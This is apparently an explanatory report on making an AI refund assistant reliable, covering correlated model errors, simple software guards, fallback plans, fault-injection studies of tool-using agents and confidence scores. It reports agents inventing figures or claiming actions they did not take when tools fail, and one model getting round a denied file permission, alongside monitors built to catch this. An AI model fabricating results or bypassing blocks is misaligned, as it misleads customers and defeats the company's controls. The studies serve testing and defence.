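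Language models also share errors when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks. Pairs from the same company agreed only about two percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for accuracy. More accurate models shared more errors, so replacing both models with better ones may make them less useful as checks on each other. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three providers. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

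Some of this agreement arises because one wrong option is more tempting than the others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for that by checking how often other models chose the same option. Across 38 models, shared errors were still more common than chance would produce. They also used a data compressor to compare the structure of the models' free-text answers. The pairs that differed most in structure had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. Differences in meaning had almost no bearing on this agreement. Comparing structure might help a company choose a second model, but Tieman and Markou have not tested whether a system built from structurally different models works better.

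These results matter much more for checking answers than for handling outages. A second model that makes the same mistakes as the first is still a good replacement while the first is down, but it can't catch those mistakes when used as a check. Suppose each model picks the wrong tariff for 10% of customers. If their errors are independent, both are wrong for 1% of customers, but if the second repeats half of the first's errors, 5% of customers get the same wrong tariff from both models. Confidence scores may not reveal these cases. In an exploratory test on 46 difficult science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT and Claude models gave their shared wrong answers consistently when asked repeatedly, though the sample is too small to show how common this is.

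In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming that failures in such software are independent, because the required failure rates are too low to measure. The refund assistant makes mistakes often enough that the company can measure the overlap by running a few hundred checked requests through both models and counting the errors they share.

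### Simple guards for complex systems

Another approach is to check a complex system with something much simpler. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Crenshaw (2008) traces to a 2001 article by the computer scientist Lui Sha. The University of Illinois course slides *Simplicity to Control Complexity* describe it as a complex, high-performance subsystem, a simple and highly reliable fallback, and a safety check that switches between them. For example, a fast program for sorting a list may be full of bugs, as long as a short program checks that the result is in order and contains the same items. If the check fails or the time runs out, a slow program that has been proved correct sorts the list instead.

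The advantage is that engineers need to verify only the small parts. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) applies this idea to AI, whose inner workings nobody understands well enough to verify. Its example is a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a permitted area. A conventional navigation system can detect when the AI pilot is about to leave that area, and then take over. A self-driving car is harder to guard because the guard also has to recognise pedestrians, which normally requires AI. A guard without AI may be limited to crude responses such as emergency braking.

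The refund assistant has both problems. Paying is like flying the drone, since ordinary software can check a payment before it leaves:

- The amount is no more than 200 euros.
- The receiving account belongs to the customer who is logged in.
- The company has not already paid a refund for the same bill.
- The day's refunds, including this one, total no more than 6,000 euros.

Without the daily limit, a faulty loop that paid 200 euros every second would cost 720,000 euros in an hour. The guard must get the customer's identity from the login system. Otherwise, if a lookup returned the wrong customer's record, both the assistant and the guard would rely on it. The guard cannot check whether the customer is owed 40 euros or 140, so it limits the size of an error without preventing it.

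Written replies are more like driving the car. For example, the assistant might tell a customer that a cable in her garden is harmless because the power is out. No simple program can recognise that this sentence is dangerous, since the danger depends on what she described and on how power lines work. A second language model might recognise it, but this guard would be as hard to verify as the assistant and may share its errors. Better models will make fewer such mistakes, but a developer still can't verify that they make none. The company can reduce the problem by having the billing system insert amounts into fixed sentences and by using fixed messages for emergencies.

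Bloomfield and Rushby still see AI checks as useful as one layer among several. In a nuclear plant, the control system runs the reactor, a limitation system corrects deviations, and a separate shutdown system guarantees safety. The limitation system can be imperfect because its job is to make disruptive and expensive shutdowns rare. Similarly, a second model could flag doubtful refunds before they reach the guard. But Bloomfield and Rushby reject simply multiplying failure rates to conclude that two systems that each fail once in 10,000 times will fail together once in 100 million, because some situations are hard for every system.

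Guards can also cause harm, for instance by blocking a genuine refund or an emergency report. They enforce only the rules that someone thought of. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft was due to a failure to verify the software against its safety requirements. They trace the failures to the requirements, which had missed or mishandled a hazard. If the company forgot the rule about one refund per bill, a guard working as specified would still approve two payments of 150 euros for the same bill.

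### Who switches, and when

In its list, the expert group asks for governance procedures to trigger the fallback. An instruction to switch "if the service deteriorates" is too vague, because the person on duty at night can't tell when it applies. A trigger needs a numerical threshold, and the company can estimate how often that threshold will cause false alarms. Suppose 2% of requests normally fail, independently of each other, and the assistant handles 1,000 requests a day in blocks of 20. Switching after two failures in a block would cause about three false alarms a day. Requiring five failures would reduce this to one in about a year and a half. If an outage stopped half of all requests, the higher threshold would still detect it in more than 99% of blocks.

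Software can act on such a trigger, but a person has to be responsible for what follows. The plan should name that person and a deputy, and state what they may do without approval, such as stopping all refunds on the busiest day of the year. Stopping payments should be easier than restarting them, because an unnecessary stop delays them by a few hours, while a premature restart can repeat the original damage.

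The plan needs two time limits. The first is how long the responsible person has to respond before the software or the deputy acts. The second is how long the fallback may run before someone decides again whether to continue it, since a makeshift arrangement that causes no complaints can easily become permanent.

A minute without errors should not be enough to return the assistant to normal operation. Otherwise, it may switch back and forth between two models, perhaps in the middle of a conversation. Before switching back, the company also has to find out whether payments with an unknown outcome went through, or the restored assistant may make them again.

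Staff have to rehearse the whole fallback plan, including the return to the main system. In a rehearsal they can discover that the backup's password has expired or that the deputy has no permission to stop payments. A rehearsal can also cause the failure it is meant to prepare for, so it is best to start with test accounts, on a working day when the engineers are present.

### A plan for the refund assistant

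A complete plan for the electricity company might look like this. The numbers are illustrative and would need adjusting to the company's own traffic.

| Trigger | Immediate response | Person and time limit | Return to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank doesn't confirm a payment within 30 seconds | Software checks its status under the same reference number and sends no second payment | Billing clerk settles the case by the end of the next working day | The bank's record shows whether the money left |
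| 5 of 20 requests to the main model fail or take over 20 seconds | Second provider's model takes over in read-only mode, behind the company's own filters | Duty engineer confirms within 15 minutes; head of customer service decides after 4 hours whether to continue | 30 minutes of successful test requests, then 10% of customers for an hour |
| Both models fail | Page with the emergency number, current tariffs and a refund form | Head of customer service calls in telephone staff within 30 minutes | Same as for the main model |
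| 5 of 20 account lookups fail | Circuit breaker opens; assistant answers only general questions | Duty engineer alerts the billing team within 15 minutes | Ten test lookups in a row succeed |
| The safety filter stops responding | Generated replies stop and the fixed page appears | Duty engineer responds within 15 minutes | Filter blocks a set of forbidden messages and lets a set of emergency reports through |
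| The guard rejects three payments in an hour, the daily limit is reached, or a clerk finds a wrong refund | All payments stop and the assistant quotes no amounts | Head of billing takes charge within an hour; any employee on duty may also stop payments | Head of billing approves the restart after staff have found the cause, checked affected refunds and repeated the tests |

The last row covers silent faults and depends on a clerk who checks 20 randomly chosen refunds a day. If a fault makes 5% of refunds wrong, the clerk has a 64% chance of checking a wrong one on the first day and a 95% chance within three days. If only 1% are wrong, the chance is 18% a day, so a rare error could continue for weeks.

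The system shows the fixed emergency warning as soon as a message contains a listed term such as "shock" or "power line", without waiting for any trigger in the table and whether or not a model is working. The list will miss a message such as "the cable is lying in my garden", so the emergency number also stays at the top of every page.

Once a month, an engineer blocks the main model for a group of test accounts and times the switch to the backup and the return. The engineer also makes the lookup return another customer's record to check that the guard rejects the payment. The company repeats these tests after every change to a model, the system prompt or the payment tool. Twice a year, the staff work through the whole plan, once while the head of billing is on holiday, so that the deputy has to decide whether payments can restart.

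## Experiments that break an assistant's tools on purpose

A fault-injection test breaks one of an assistant's tools on purpose, for example by making an account lookup return another customer's record. Researchers run thousands of these tests, mostly on agents, which are assistants that complete a task through a series of tool calls. Some of the results contradict each other, usually because of differences in test design that aren't apparent from the headline figures.

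### How to build a test

A fault test begins with fault-free runs, which show how often the assistant makes mistakes anyway. If the refund assistant gets 12 refunds in 100 wrong with a broken lookup, that is alarming if it normally makes no mistakes, but no great change if it normally gets 10 wrong. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) measured this baseline in two ways for agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for tool calls. In one set of fault-free runs, the agents called their tools directly. In the other, the calls passed through the program that would later insert the faults but did not yet change anything. The scores hardly differed, so the drop that followed once the program started inserting faults was not caused by routing the calls through it.

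The tester then lists the faults and decides which call each one affects and how long it lasts. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) had agents read files, query small databases and do sums, and introduced one of nine types of fault at a call chosen in advance. A timeout or a locked database cleared up on half of the retries, but a denied permission or a truncated table persisted. They also gave each task a second route to the correct answer, so an agent that noticed the fault could still succeed.

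*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents software that isolates the fault even more strictly. It records every tool result during a fault-free run, then replays the run with those results, changing only one. If the agent now behaves differently, the changed result is very probably the reason.

One run per task is not enough, because a language model picks its words partly at random. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) ran every task twice and counted how often both runs succeeded. Without any faults, 87.5% of single runs on travel bookings succeeded, but only 75% of those tasks succeeded both times. Gupta also reworded the requests, for example by adding irrelevant details or a correction halfway through. Success over all tasks fell from 97% to 88%, and to 84% when tools failed as well. A company that tests only with neatly worded requests will therefore overestimate how often its assistant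 succeeds, even when no tools fail. Turning the randomness setting down to zero doesn't remove all the variation between runs. Mazumder and Lia did that, yet one of their agents passed 77 of 120 scenarios in the main test and 72 in the baseline for a later test.

Finally, the tester has to grade the runs. The assistant can write "I have refunded 40 euros" without having done so, which is why Gupta's software counts a flight as booked only if a confirmed reservation exists under the right passenger's name. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, counted actions in the outside system separately from the agent's own log, which is how an engineer would catch a double refund. The reply still matters, because if the bank paid once but the assistant tells the customer that the payment failed, she may ask an employee, who pays her again.

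Many researchers use another language model as the grader, which can introduce new errors. In the MCP study, the grader gave 9.8 out of 10 for task fulfilment to an agent that had converted units from memory and never called the conversion tool. A fault in the tool could not have affected this run, so the high score is not evidence of fault tolerance. Kaynar and colleagues found that two AI graders agreed on only 67% of runs when they had to name the kind of misbehaviour. They agreed on 94% when they were shown the correct answer and only had to decide whether the agent had given it, asserted something false or admitted failure.

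### What a fault rate and a zero mean

Testers often set the fault rate per tool call, and readers can easily mistake it for the share of tasks affected. If each call has an independent 10% chance of a fault, a task with five calls has a 41% chance of at least one fault (1 − 0.9⁵). The chance rises to 65% with ten calls and 88% with twenty.

Two agents tested at the same fault rate per call may thus face different conditions. Suppose one agent issues a refund in three calls, and a more careful agent makes three extra calls to check its work. If each call has a 10% chance of a fault, the first agent encounters at least one fault in 27% of runs and the careful one in 47%. If the careful agent fails more often, its greater exposure to faults may fully explain the difference.

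The remedy is to log every fault that actually occurs. Iannillo and colleagues did this and found that the mix of faults differed from their plan. Results with wrong words in them made up 12.5% of the planned faults but 29% of those that occurred. The agents kept calling tools that returned such text, and these runs averaged 7.5 faults, compared with 4.2 in runs with permanent error messages. This suggests that the agents often did not notice the wrong words. In the study by Kaynar and colleagues, the agent never made the call with the planned fault in 118 of 2,100 runs. They kept those runs in their results, so their percentages cover all planned faults, including those that never occurred.

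Even if a test finds no failures, the true failure rate may be above zero. Suppose the refund assistant completes 300 test runs with a faulty payment tool and never makes a wrong payment. If its true rate of wrong payments were 1%, it would have about a 5% chance of this result, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The test therefore rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but it can't rule out 0.5%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after a test with no failures is 3 divided by the number of runs. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 runs with no wrong payments. One wrong payment in 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

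This limit applies only to requests where the fault occurs. If the payment tool misbehaves on 2% of 1,000 requests a day, a 1% rate of wrong payments among those 20 requests would mean one wrong payment every five days. The company has to get the 2% figure from its own records.

The rule also assumes that the runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same task are not. In Xu's study, the best-protected system repeated no action in 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, which would put the upper limit at 1.5% if the trials were independent. But Xu constructed only 24 cases and reused them throughout. If each case always turns out the same way, the upper limit is about 12% of such cases. A company looking for rare but serious errors therefore learns more from running 300 different past refunds once each than from running ten refunds 30 times each, though it still needs some repeats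 to see how much the results vary.

### The studies side by side

Unlike most of the other studies, *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) uses no language model in its main test. Fixed programs stand in for the agent and its tools, so the test compares only the software that handles failures. Xu also leaves the model out while the faults occur, and replays requests that two models produced earlier.

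| Study | Tested system | Size | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta | Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, handling bookings, orders and support tickets | 20 tasks, 1,280 runs | Timeouts, rate limits and damaged data, at a set rate per call |
| Iannillo and colleagues | Two open OpenAI models with 20 and 120 billion parameters, each in three agent frameworks | 25 tasks, 1,350 runs, a third of them with faults | Mixture taken from public fault reports, 91% permanent |
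| Mazumder and Lia | Five agents built on Gemini 2.5 Flash (two versions), DeepSeek V4 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 mini | 120 scenarios per agent | Twelve types, one per scenario |
| Babu and Agrawal | Five ways of handling failures, mostly without a live model | 100 tasks, 9,000 runs in the main test | Seven detectable types; plausible wrong results in a separate test |
| Xu | Software that carries out an agent's actions | 24 cases, 7,513 trials on each of two computers | Crashes, lost confirmations, repeated requests and others |
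| Kaynar and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 tasks, 2,100 runs with faults | Nine types, one per run |

### Silent faults compared with loud ones

Mazumder and Lia grouped the tool faults by how visible they were to the agent. The five agents together passed 184 of 200 scenarios with timeouts, error messages, denied permissions or renamed data fields, and 95 of 200 in which the tool returned outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty results without an error message. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, with the year beside it. Three of the agents presented that figure as current.

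Kaynar and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted false answers. Agents said something false in 38% of runs with a truncated result, compared with 6% to 16% for the other eight types of fault. In one case, an agent read half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

Different faults suited different tasks, so the researchers ran a further experiment to separate the effect of the fault from the effect of the task. They chose one tool call in each of 27 tasks and changed only what it returned. A misleading partial result led to false answers in 35% of runs, an empty one in 20%, and a plain statement that the data was unavailable in 16%. This is the best evidence in these studies that the content of a faulty result, not just the presence of a fault, causes false answers. It is less clear how many of the errors would have happened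 without a fault, because Kaynar and colleagues do not report the results of their 360 fault-free tests.

Whether silent faults are worse also depends on what the tester counts. Agents that met a denied permission gave a correct answer in only 7% of runs, but they admitted failure in 78%. With truncated data, they were correct in 40%. A tester who counts only correct answers would call the denied permission far more damaging. The ranking reverses if a wrong answer costs 20 euros and a referral 2 euros, as assumed earlier, because truncated data would then cost about 8.10 euros per request on average and a denied permission about 4.60.

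Gupta's figures seem to contradict this. Agents succeeded in 97.5% of runs with partial tool results and in 93.75% with rate limits, where a tool rejects calls because it has received too many. However, each figure is based on only 80 runs, so the gap is two failures versus five. Gupta also inserted faults at random, in roughly 17.5% of calls, so many runs would have had none, whereas Kaynar and colleagues aimed a fault at a particular call in every run. The tasks also differ, since an agent can often book a meeting correctly from an incomplete list but can't add up a column with half the rows missing.

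A similar difference explains the results for outdated information. Babu and Agrawal's recovery software handled every case, while no agent in the AgentCheck study passed more than six of ten. In Babu and Agrawal's main test, outdated information is a detectable fault, meaning that the software receives a signal and can fetch newer data. In AgentCheck, the agent has to notice for itself that a date is too old. The refund assistant gets such a signal if the company's software compares the date on each tariff sheet with the customer's contract. Otherwise, the model has to notice the mismatch itself.

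Iannillo and colleagues provide some evidence of how common each kind is. They had a language model classify 57,240 discussions from 1,774 public projects that offer MCP tools. Among the failures whose type and duration the model could determine, 71% came with an explicit error, 19% were wrong results without one, and the rest were delays or missing responses. Developers can report only what they notice, so the true share of silent faults may be higher.

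### Whether a stronger model copes better

In the study by Kaynar and colleagues, stronger models recovered from faults more often. The smallest model gave a correct answer in 19% of runs with faults, the larger Llama model in 33%, Claude Haiku in 63% and DeepSeek in 68%. But Claude Haiku gave false answers in 19% of runs, about as often as the larger Llama model and more than three times as often as DeepSeek. A model that often works around faults may therefore still give false answers when it can't, instead of reporting the failure.

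The improvement also varied by fault. When a tool plainly reported that its data was unavailable, the smallest model still gave a false answer in 33% of runs, while DeepSeek never did. When the tool returned a misleading partial result, the smallest model gave a false answer in 37% of runs and DeepSeek in 25%. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model, but they calculate that fault type explains only 6% of the variation in false answers and the model 4%, which is too little to support a firm ranking.

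The choice of model also mattered in the AgentCheck study, where agents' totals ranged from 77 to 105 passes. The best agent, built on DeepSeek, passed 39 of 40 scenarios with visible tool faults and 29 of 40 with bad data. The weakest, built on Llama, passed 26 and 13, respectively.

Iannillo and colleagues found no such advantage. Scores for task completion fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10 under faults, and the larger model kept no larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one. It also finished fewer runs, 91.1% compared with 95.6%, although chance could explain that difference. Three features of the design limit the conclusion:

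- Most faults were permanent and affected every tool from the first call onwards. If everything is broken, even an excellent model has nothing to work with.
- The two models scored almost the same without faults (8.37 and 8.13 on completed runs), so on these tasks the larger one was hardly the stronger one.
- Nearly all of the larger model's unfinished runs hit the time limit. Larger models usually run more slowly on the same hardware, so speed may have mattered as much as judgement.

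Given the uncertainty, the larger model could be moderately better or worse. Gupta also found almost no difference between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, although Gemini cost 1/82 as much to run. But both models completed nearly all the tasks as originally worded, which left little room for a difference to appear. Together, the studies suggest that a stronger model helps when there is another way to reach the answer and the model can detect that it needs one.

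A capable model may also find a workaround that the company wanted to prevent. Kaynar and colleagues at first prevented agents from changing file permissions. When they lifted this restriction, DeepSeek's share of correct answers on tasks with a denied permission rose from 10% to 82%, while the smallest model barely improved. They count such workarounds as recovery, but under Mazumder and Lia's rules, an agent that works around a denied permission fails the scenario. The stricter rule is right for the refund assistant, because the payment tool may have blocked a payment to stop a mistake. The company should decide before the test which workarounds count as failures.

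### Retries

Retries help only with brief faults, so their success in a test depends largely on how long the tester makes the faults last. In a second AgentCheck experiment, Mazumder and Lia added automatic retries to their weakest agent, which then passed all ten timeout scenarios, up from three. With outdated data, it passed four scenarios before the change and three after, because a repeated call returns the same old figure. In the MCP study, temporary and intermittent faults accounted for only 9 of 1,905 events, so retries had almost no chance to help. The agents still often repeated a failing call with slightly different inputs, as if they had made a mistake in the request.

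Babu and Agrawal compared plain retries with software that first classifies the failure and then picks a matching response, such as fetching newer documents or switching to another tool. A system without any recovery completed 70.1% of tasks, plain retries raised this to 94.5%, and the classifying software reached 98.8%. The gap was largest when each method had only one recovery attempt, with the classifying software completing 94.0% of tasks and plain retries 85.3%. With five attempts, the classifying software reached 100% and plain retries 99.2%. A company whose tools mostly have brief faults may therefore do nearly as well with a few retries, which need much simpler software.

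Among runs with lasting faults in Kaynar and colleagues' data, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times gave false answers in 7% of cases, compared with 21% for those that repeated it at most once. False answers therefore do not usually come after a long series of failed attempts. When a tool returned partial or garbled data, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs and carried on with what they had. The lower rate of false answers among agents that retried more does not show that making an agent retry more would make it more honest, because the runs with many retries are mainly those in which a tool kept refusing, and agents seldom mistake a refusal for data.

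Retrying an action such as a payment risks repeating it. Xu's three simpler systems each repeated an action in 117 of 200 trials, while a system with stable reference numbers repeated none. This supports using idempotency keys, provided that the outside system honours them. But with a key alone, the company still can't know whether the first attempt worked. When Xu removed the step in which the protected system checks the outcome with the outside system, it still repeated nothing, but it could not determine whether the action had taken place after any of the 100 crashes that followed a completed action. With that step included, it determined the outcome in all 100 cases.

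In a separate test with lost or delayed confirmations, the simpler systems repeated 66 of 100 actions. The other 34 were all status changes that the outside system allowed only from a particular earlier status. The electricity company could protect refunds the same way by letting its billing system mark a refund case as "paid" only while the case is still "open", and by requiring this change before each transfer.

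Xu also found that the protection slowed processing, with the full system handling about one seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. When the full system could not save its record of an action, it usually blocked the action from being marked complete, leaving 75 of 100 such cases unresolved. Few customers would notice the extra time on a refund, but the unresolved cases are more troublesome because somebody has to settle them by hand.

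### Reflection and separate checks

Developers can also have the model review its own failures before trying again. Gupta compared a standard agent, which alternates between written reasoning and tool calls, with one that adds this review step. The standard agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults and the reviewing agent from 35 of 52. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance, so the result doesn't prove that the review step does harm, but it gives developers no reason to add one.

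Removing the written reasoning altogether was clearly harmful in Kaynar and colleagues' tests. False answers rose from 17% to 26%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 46%. This does not contradict Gupta, because reasoning before each step can help the model detect that a table looks too short, whereas a review after a failure starts only when something has visibly gone wrong, and a silent fault may never trigger it.

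Instructions have the same weakness. Kaynar and colleagues added a sentence telling agents to report missing data and never to invent a value. False answers fell from 17% to 14% overall, mostly in cases where a tool had returned an error. With truncated data they rose from 38% to 40%, presumably because an agent can't follow the instruction if it hasn't detected that data is missing.

The researchers then added a monitor, in which a second, stronger model watches for signs of trouble and ordinary code checks the final answer. The code checks whether the answer's figures appear in any tool result and recalculates simple totals. If the check fails, the agent may revise its answer once. Correct answers rose from 46% to 56%, and false ones fell from 17% to 11%. An earlier version only asked the second model whether the answer was invented. Of its 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39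 were to correct ones, so much of the monitor's value comes from the code.

Even the improved monitor missed most cases of truncated data, and false answers fell only from 38% to 32%. The second model starts monitoring only after an error, and truncation doesn't cause one. The code check also accepts a total calculated from half a table, because the total matches the rows that the tool returned.

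Babu and Agrawal report a far better result. When tools returned plausible but wrong results, systems without a verifier passed on the error in 13% to 18% of runs, while the system with a verifier never did. Their benchmark has known correct answers, and they limit the claim to the kinds of error they planted. In a smaller test with a live model, the verifier raised the number of successful runs from 29 to 30 out of 30, which adds little evidence.

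The two results are compatible if catching a silent fault requires information that the faulty tool did not supply. To catch a truncated billing history, for example, the company's software could compare the number of bills with the number of months since the contract began. For the faults that remained despite their remedies, Mazumder and Lia recommend checks of this kind, such as comparing dates and results from several calls. These checks are specific to each task, so the company has to write them itself.

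Using every remedy at once may not give the best results. In the AgentCheck experiment, retries alone fixed all ten timeout scenarios, but the assistant passed only six with all the remedies combined. Ten scenarios are too few to establish a reliable difference, but the result is a good reason to test remedies together as well as separately.

### How far the results apply to a real service

Most of these tools are small imitations. Gupta simulated an airline with a list in memory, and Kaynar and colleagues used a real file system but a local stand-in for the web. Iannillo and colleagues connected their agents to 25 working MCP servers, some with live data. None of the experiments combines a slow billing system, unusually worded customer messages and busy employees, as could happen on a stormy evening. Mazumder and Lia insert one fault at a time and note that they did not test combinations.

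The task sets are small and often easy. When almost every run succeeds, as in Gupta's study and in Babu and Agrawal's live-model test, the researchers can't distinguish good designs from mediocre ones. The percentages also depend on which 20 or 30 tasks they wrote. In the MCP study, task completion fell by 19% for unit conversion and by 97% for a task about trends in computer games, so a different selection could have produced a very different average.

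The results are also dated, because GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the Llama models are well behind the models that companies can rent now. Kaynar and colleagues used one of the newest, Claude Opus 5.5, but only to grade the answers. Newer models probably recover more often, but silent faults are likely to remain difficult for longer. DeepSeek, the most reliable of the four agents in Kaynar's study, still gave false answers in 27% of runs with truncated data, and no model can detect a gap that leaves no trace in its input.

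The most favourable results for remedies come from researchers who also chose the faults. Babu and Agrawal's software has a planned response for each of the seven types of fault in their main test, so the test shows that those responses work but not how the software would handle a type it has no plan for. Xu designed the protection, the faults and the outside system. Mazumder and Lia took 56 of their 120 scenarios from other researchers' collections, but they wrote every scenario with bad data themselves and ask readers to treat their findings as a hypothesis. The MCP study has less of this problem because it offers no remedy and takes its mixture of faults from public reports, though the researchers still had to decide details such as how many words to corrupt.

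The electricity company would have the same conflict of interest if the engineers who wrote the payment guard also chose the faults used to test it. They would include the double payment and the wrong account, since they built the guard to stop both. A billing clerk might suggest a customer who moved house in the middle of a billing period, or two customers with the same name at one address. The company could ask the clerk to prepare half the test cases and keep them from the engineers until the guard is finished.

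## Experiments on whether confidence scores single out wrong answers

The cost rule needs the probability that an answer is correct, and the refund assistant's replies don't come with one. Researchers have tested several scores as substitutes. Most are lower on average for wrong answers than for right ones, but they miss some kinds of error almost completely.

### How to obtain a score

A language model calculates a probability for every word or part of a word it writes, and some providers return these probabilities with the text. If the assistant only has to name one of four tariffs, the probability of that name can serve as the confidence score. The probability of a whole sentence is less useful because it also depends on the wording. Developers can also ask the model whether its answer is true and use the probability of the word "True" as the score.

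Classifiers trained on activations need deeper access to the model, because activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The developer records the activations for a set of checked answers, then trains a small program to predict from them whether an answer is correct.

| Signal | What the developer does | Extra cost per answer | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | Averages the probabilities of the words in the answer | Almost none | Provider must return them |
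| Stated confidence | Asks the model for a number or phrase along with the answer | A few more words | Text only |
| Agreement | Repeats the question and takes the share of the most common answer | One full answer per repetition | Text only |
| Semantic entropy | Groups repeated answers by meaning and measures how much they disagree | The same, plus comparisons of meaning | Text only, in its simpler version |
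| Activation classifier | Trains a program on the model's internal numbers | Almost none, once trained | The model itself |
| Second model as judge | Asks another model whether the answer is correct | One call to that model | Text only |

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) likewise reports that obtaining word probabilities or stated confidence needs a single run, while measuring agreement between *k* samples needs *k* runs. Limited access to the model rules out more methods than computing requirements do. Of the 27 methods that *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compared on medical consultations, only 11 work from the text alone.

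### Semantic entropy with five answers

A customer asks how much money she will get back. The company's software puts the question to the model five times, with some randomness in the choice of words:

1. "You will get 40 euros back."
2. "Your refund comes to €40."
3. "We owe you forty euros."
4. "Your refund is 140 euros."
5. "You are not owed a refund."

Another model then compares the answers and puts two in the same group only if each implies the other. The first three answers form one group and the other two each form their own, so the groups' shares (p) are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Entropy is the sum of −p × ln(p) over the groups, here 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.95. It would be 0 if all five answers meant the same and 1.61 if they all differed. Without the grouping, it would also be 1.61, because all five sentences are worded differently even though three name the same amount.

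Five samples can produce only seven different values, so the scale is coarse. The 0.95 is also not a probability, so the company would have to check past requests to find out how often the most common answer was correct at that value.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) introduced two versions of this measure. The version described above needs only the text of the answers, while the other weights each answer by its word probabilities. They performed about equally well. The software that compares meanings can make mistakes. When a model gave "1 October 1998" in some samples and "1998" in others, the software treated them as different answers and indicated uncertainty where there was hardly any.

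Researchers often compare confidence scores by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and arithmetic, with ten samples per question. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for word probabilities without grouping. Two methods adapted from Kadavath and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) also did worse than semantic entropy. Asking the model whether its answer was true reached 0.70, and a classifier trained on the model's activations reached 0.69. The classifier did worse still on types of question it had not seen in training.

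In this test, the researchers withheld the passages that contained the answers because the models would otherwise have made too few mistakes to study. The refund assistant is usually given the tariff sheet, so it may make different kinds of errors.

Later work mostly tried to reduce the computation required. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a statistical estimate that takes less computation, and *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a classifier to predict semantic entropy from activations, which removes the need for repeated answers.

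### Stated confidence and repeated answers

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so each repeated run takes a lot of computation. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compares stated confidence with agreement between runs in three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. It also averages the two signals. For example, if two runs both arrive at 40 euros and state 90% and 80% confidence, agreement is 1, average confidence is 0.85 and the combined score is 0.925. The table shows AUROC for each group of subjects.

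| Subjects | Stated confidence, one run | Agreement, two runs | Agreement, eight runs | Combined, two runs | Combined, eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Sciences, health and economics | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Humanities, law and business | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

On average, two runs with both signals were better than eight runs with agreement alone, but results varied widely between subjects. With two runs and both signals, business questions reached 0.84 but law questions only 0.65, so a company shouldn't assume a score that works for calculations will also work for contract terms.

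Other studies rank the signals differently. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists three earlier comparisons, one favouring stated confidence, one word probabilities and one agreement. It argues that the best signal can change with the measurement method, even for identical answers. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) tested newer closed models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It tracked how the reasoning text converged on an answer and how well that text covered the possible answers. Once the score included these two signals, stated confidence added information in only 6 of 18 settings. This suggests that stated confidence partly repeats information already in the reasoning. It does not contradict Del and colleagues, who had no such signals to compare with stated confidence.

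The cost rule needs actual probabilities, not just a good ranking. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models from 2025 or earlier, found that stated confidence averaged 88%, while 79% of the answers were correct. The gap varied with difficulty. Models were overconfident on logic puzzles from law school admission tests and mostly underconfident on easy science questions. Applying the same correction to every score, such as subtracting nine points, would therefore make the scores for easy requests less accurate.

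To isolate difficulty, researchers asked each model to guess a person's age at death and state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supply the true probability. On the one-year questions, models stated 34% on average, while the true figure was about 10%. Over the whole test, the average gap between stated and true probability was about 4 percentage points for reasoning models and 15 for ordinary chat models. Part of this difference may be because the chat models include some of the oldest models in the study.

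*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites work by Lacombe and colleagues in which larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that extra training improved calibration on 16 benchmarks. A company that rents its model usually has to correct the confidence scores afterwards instead of training the model further.

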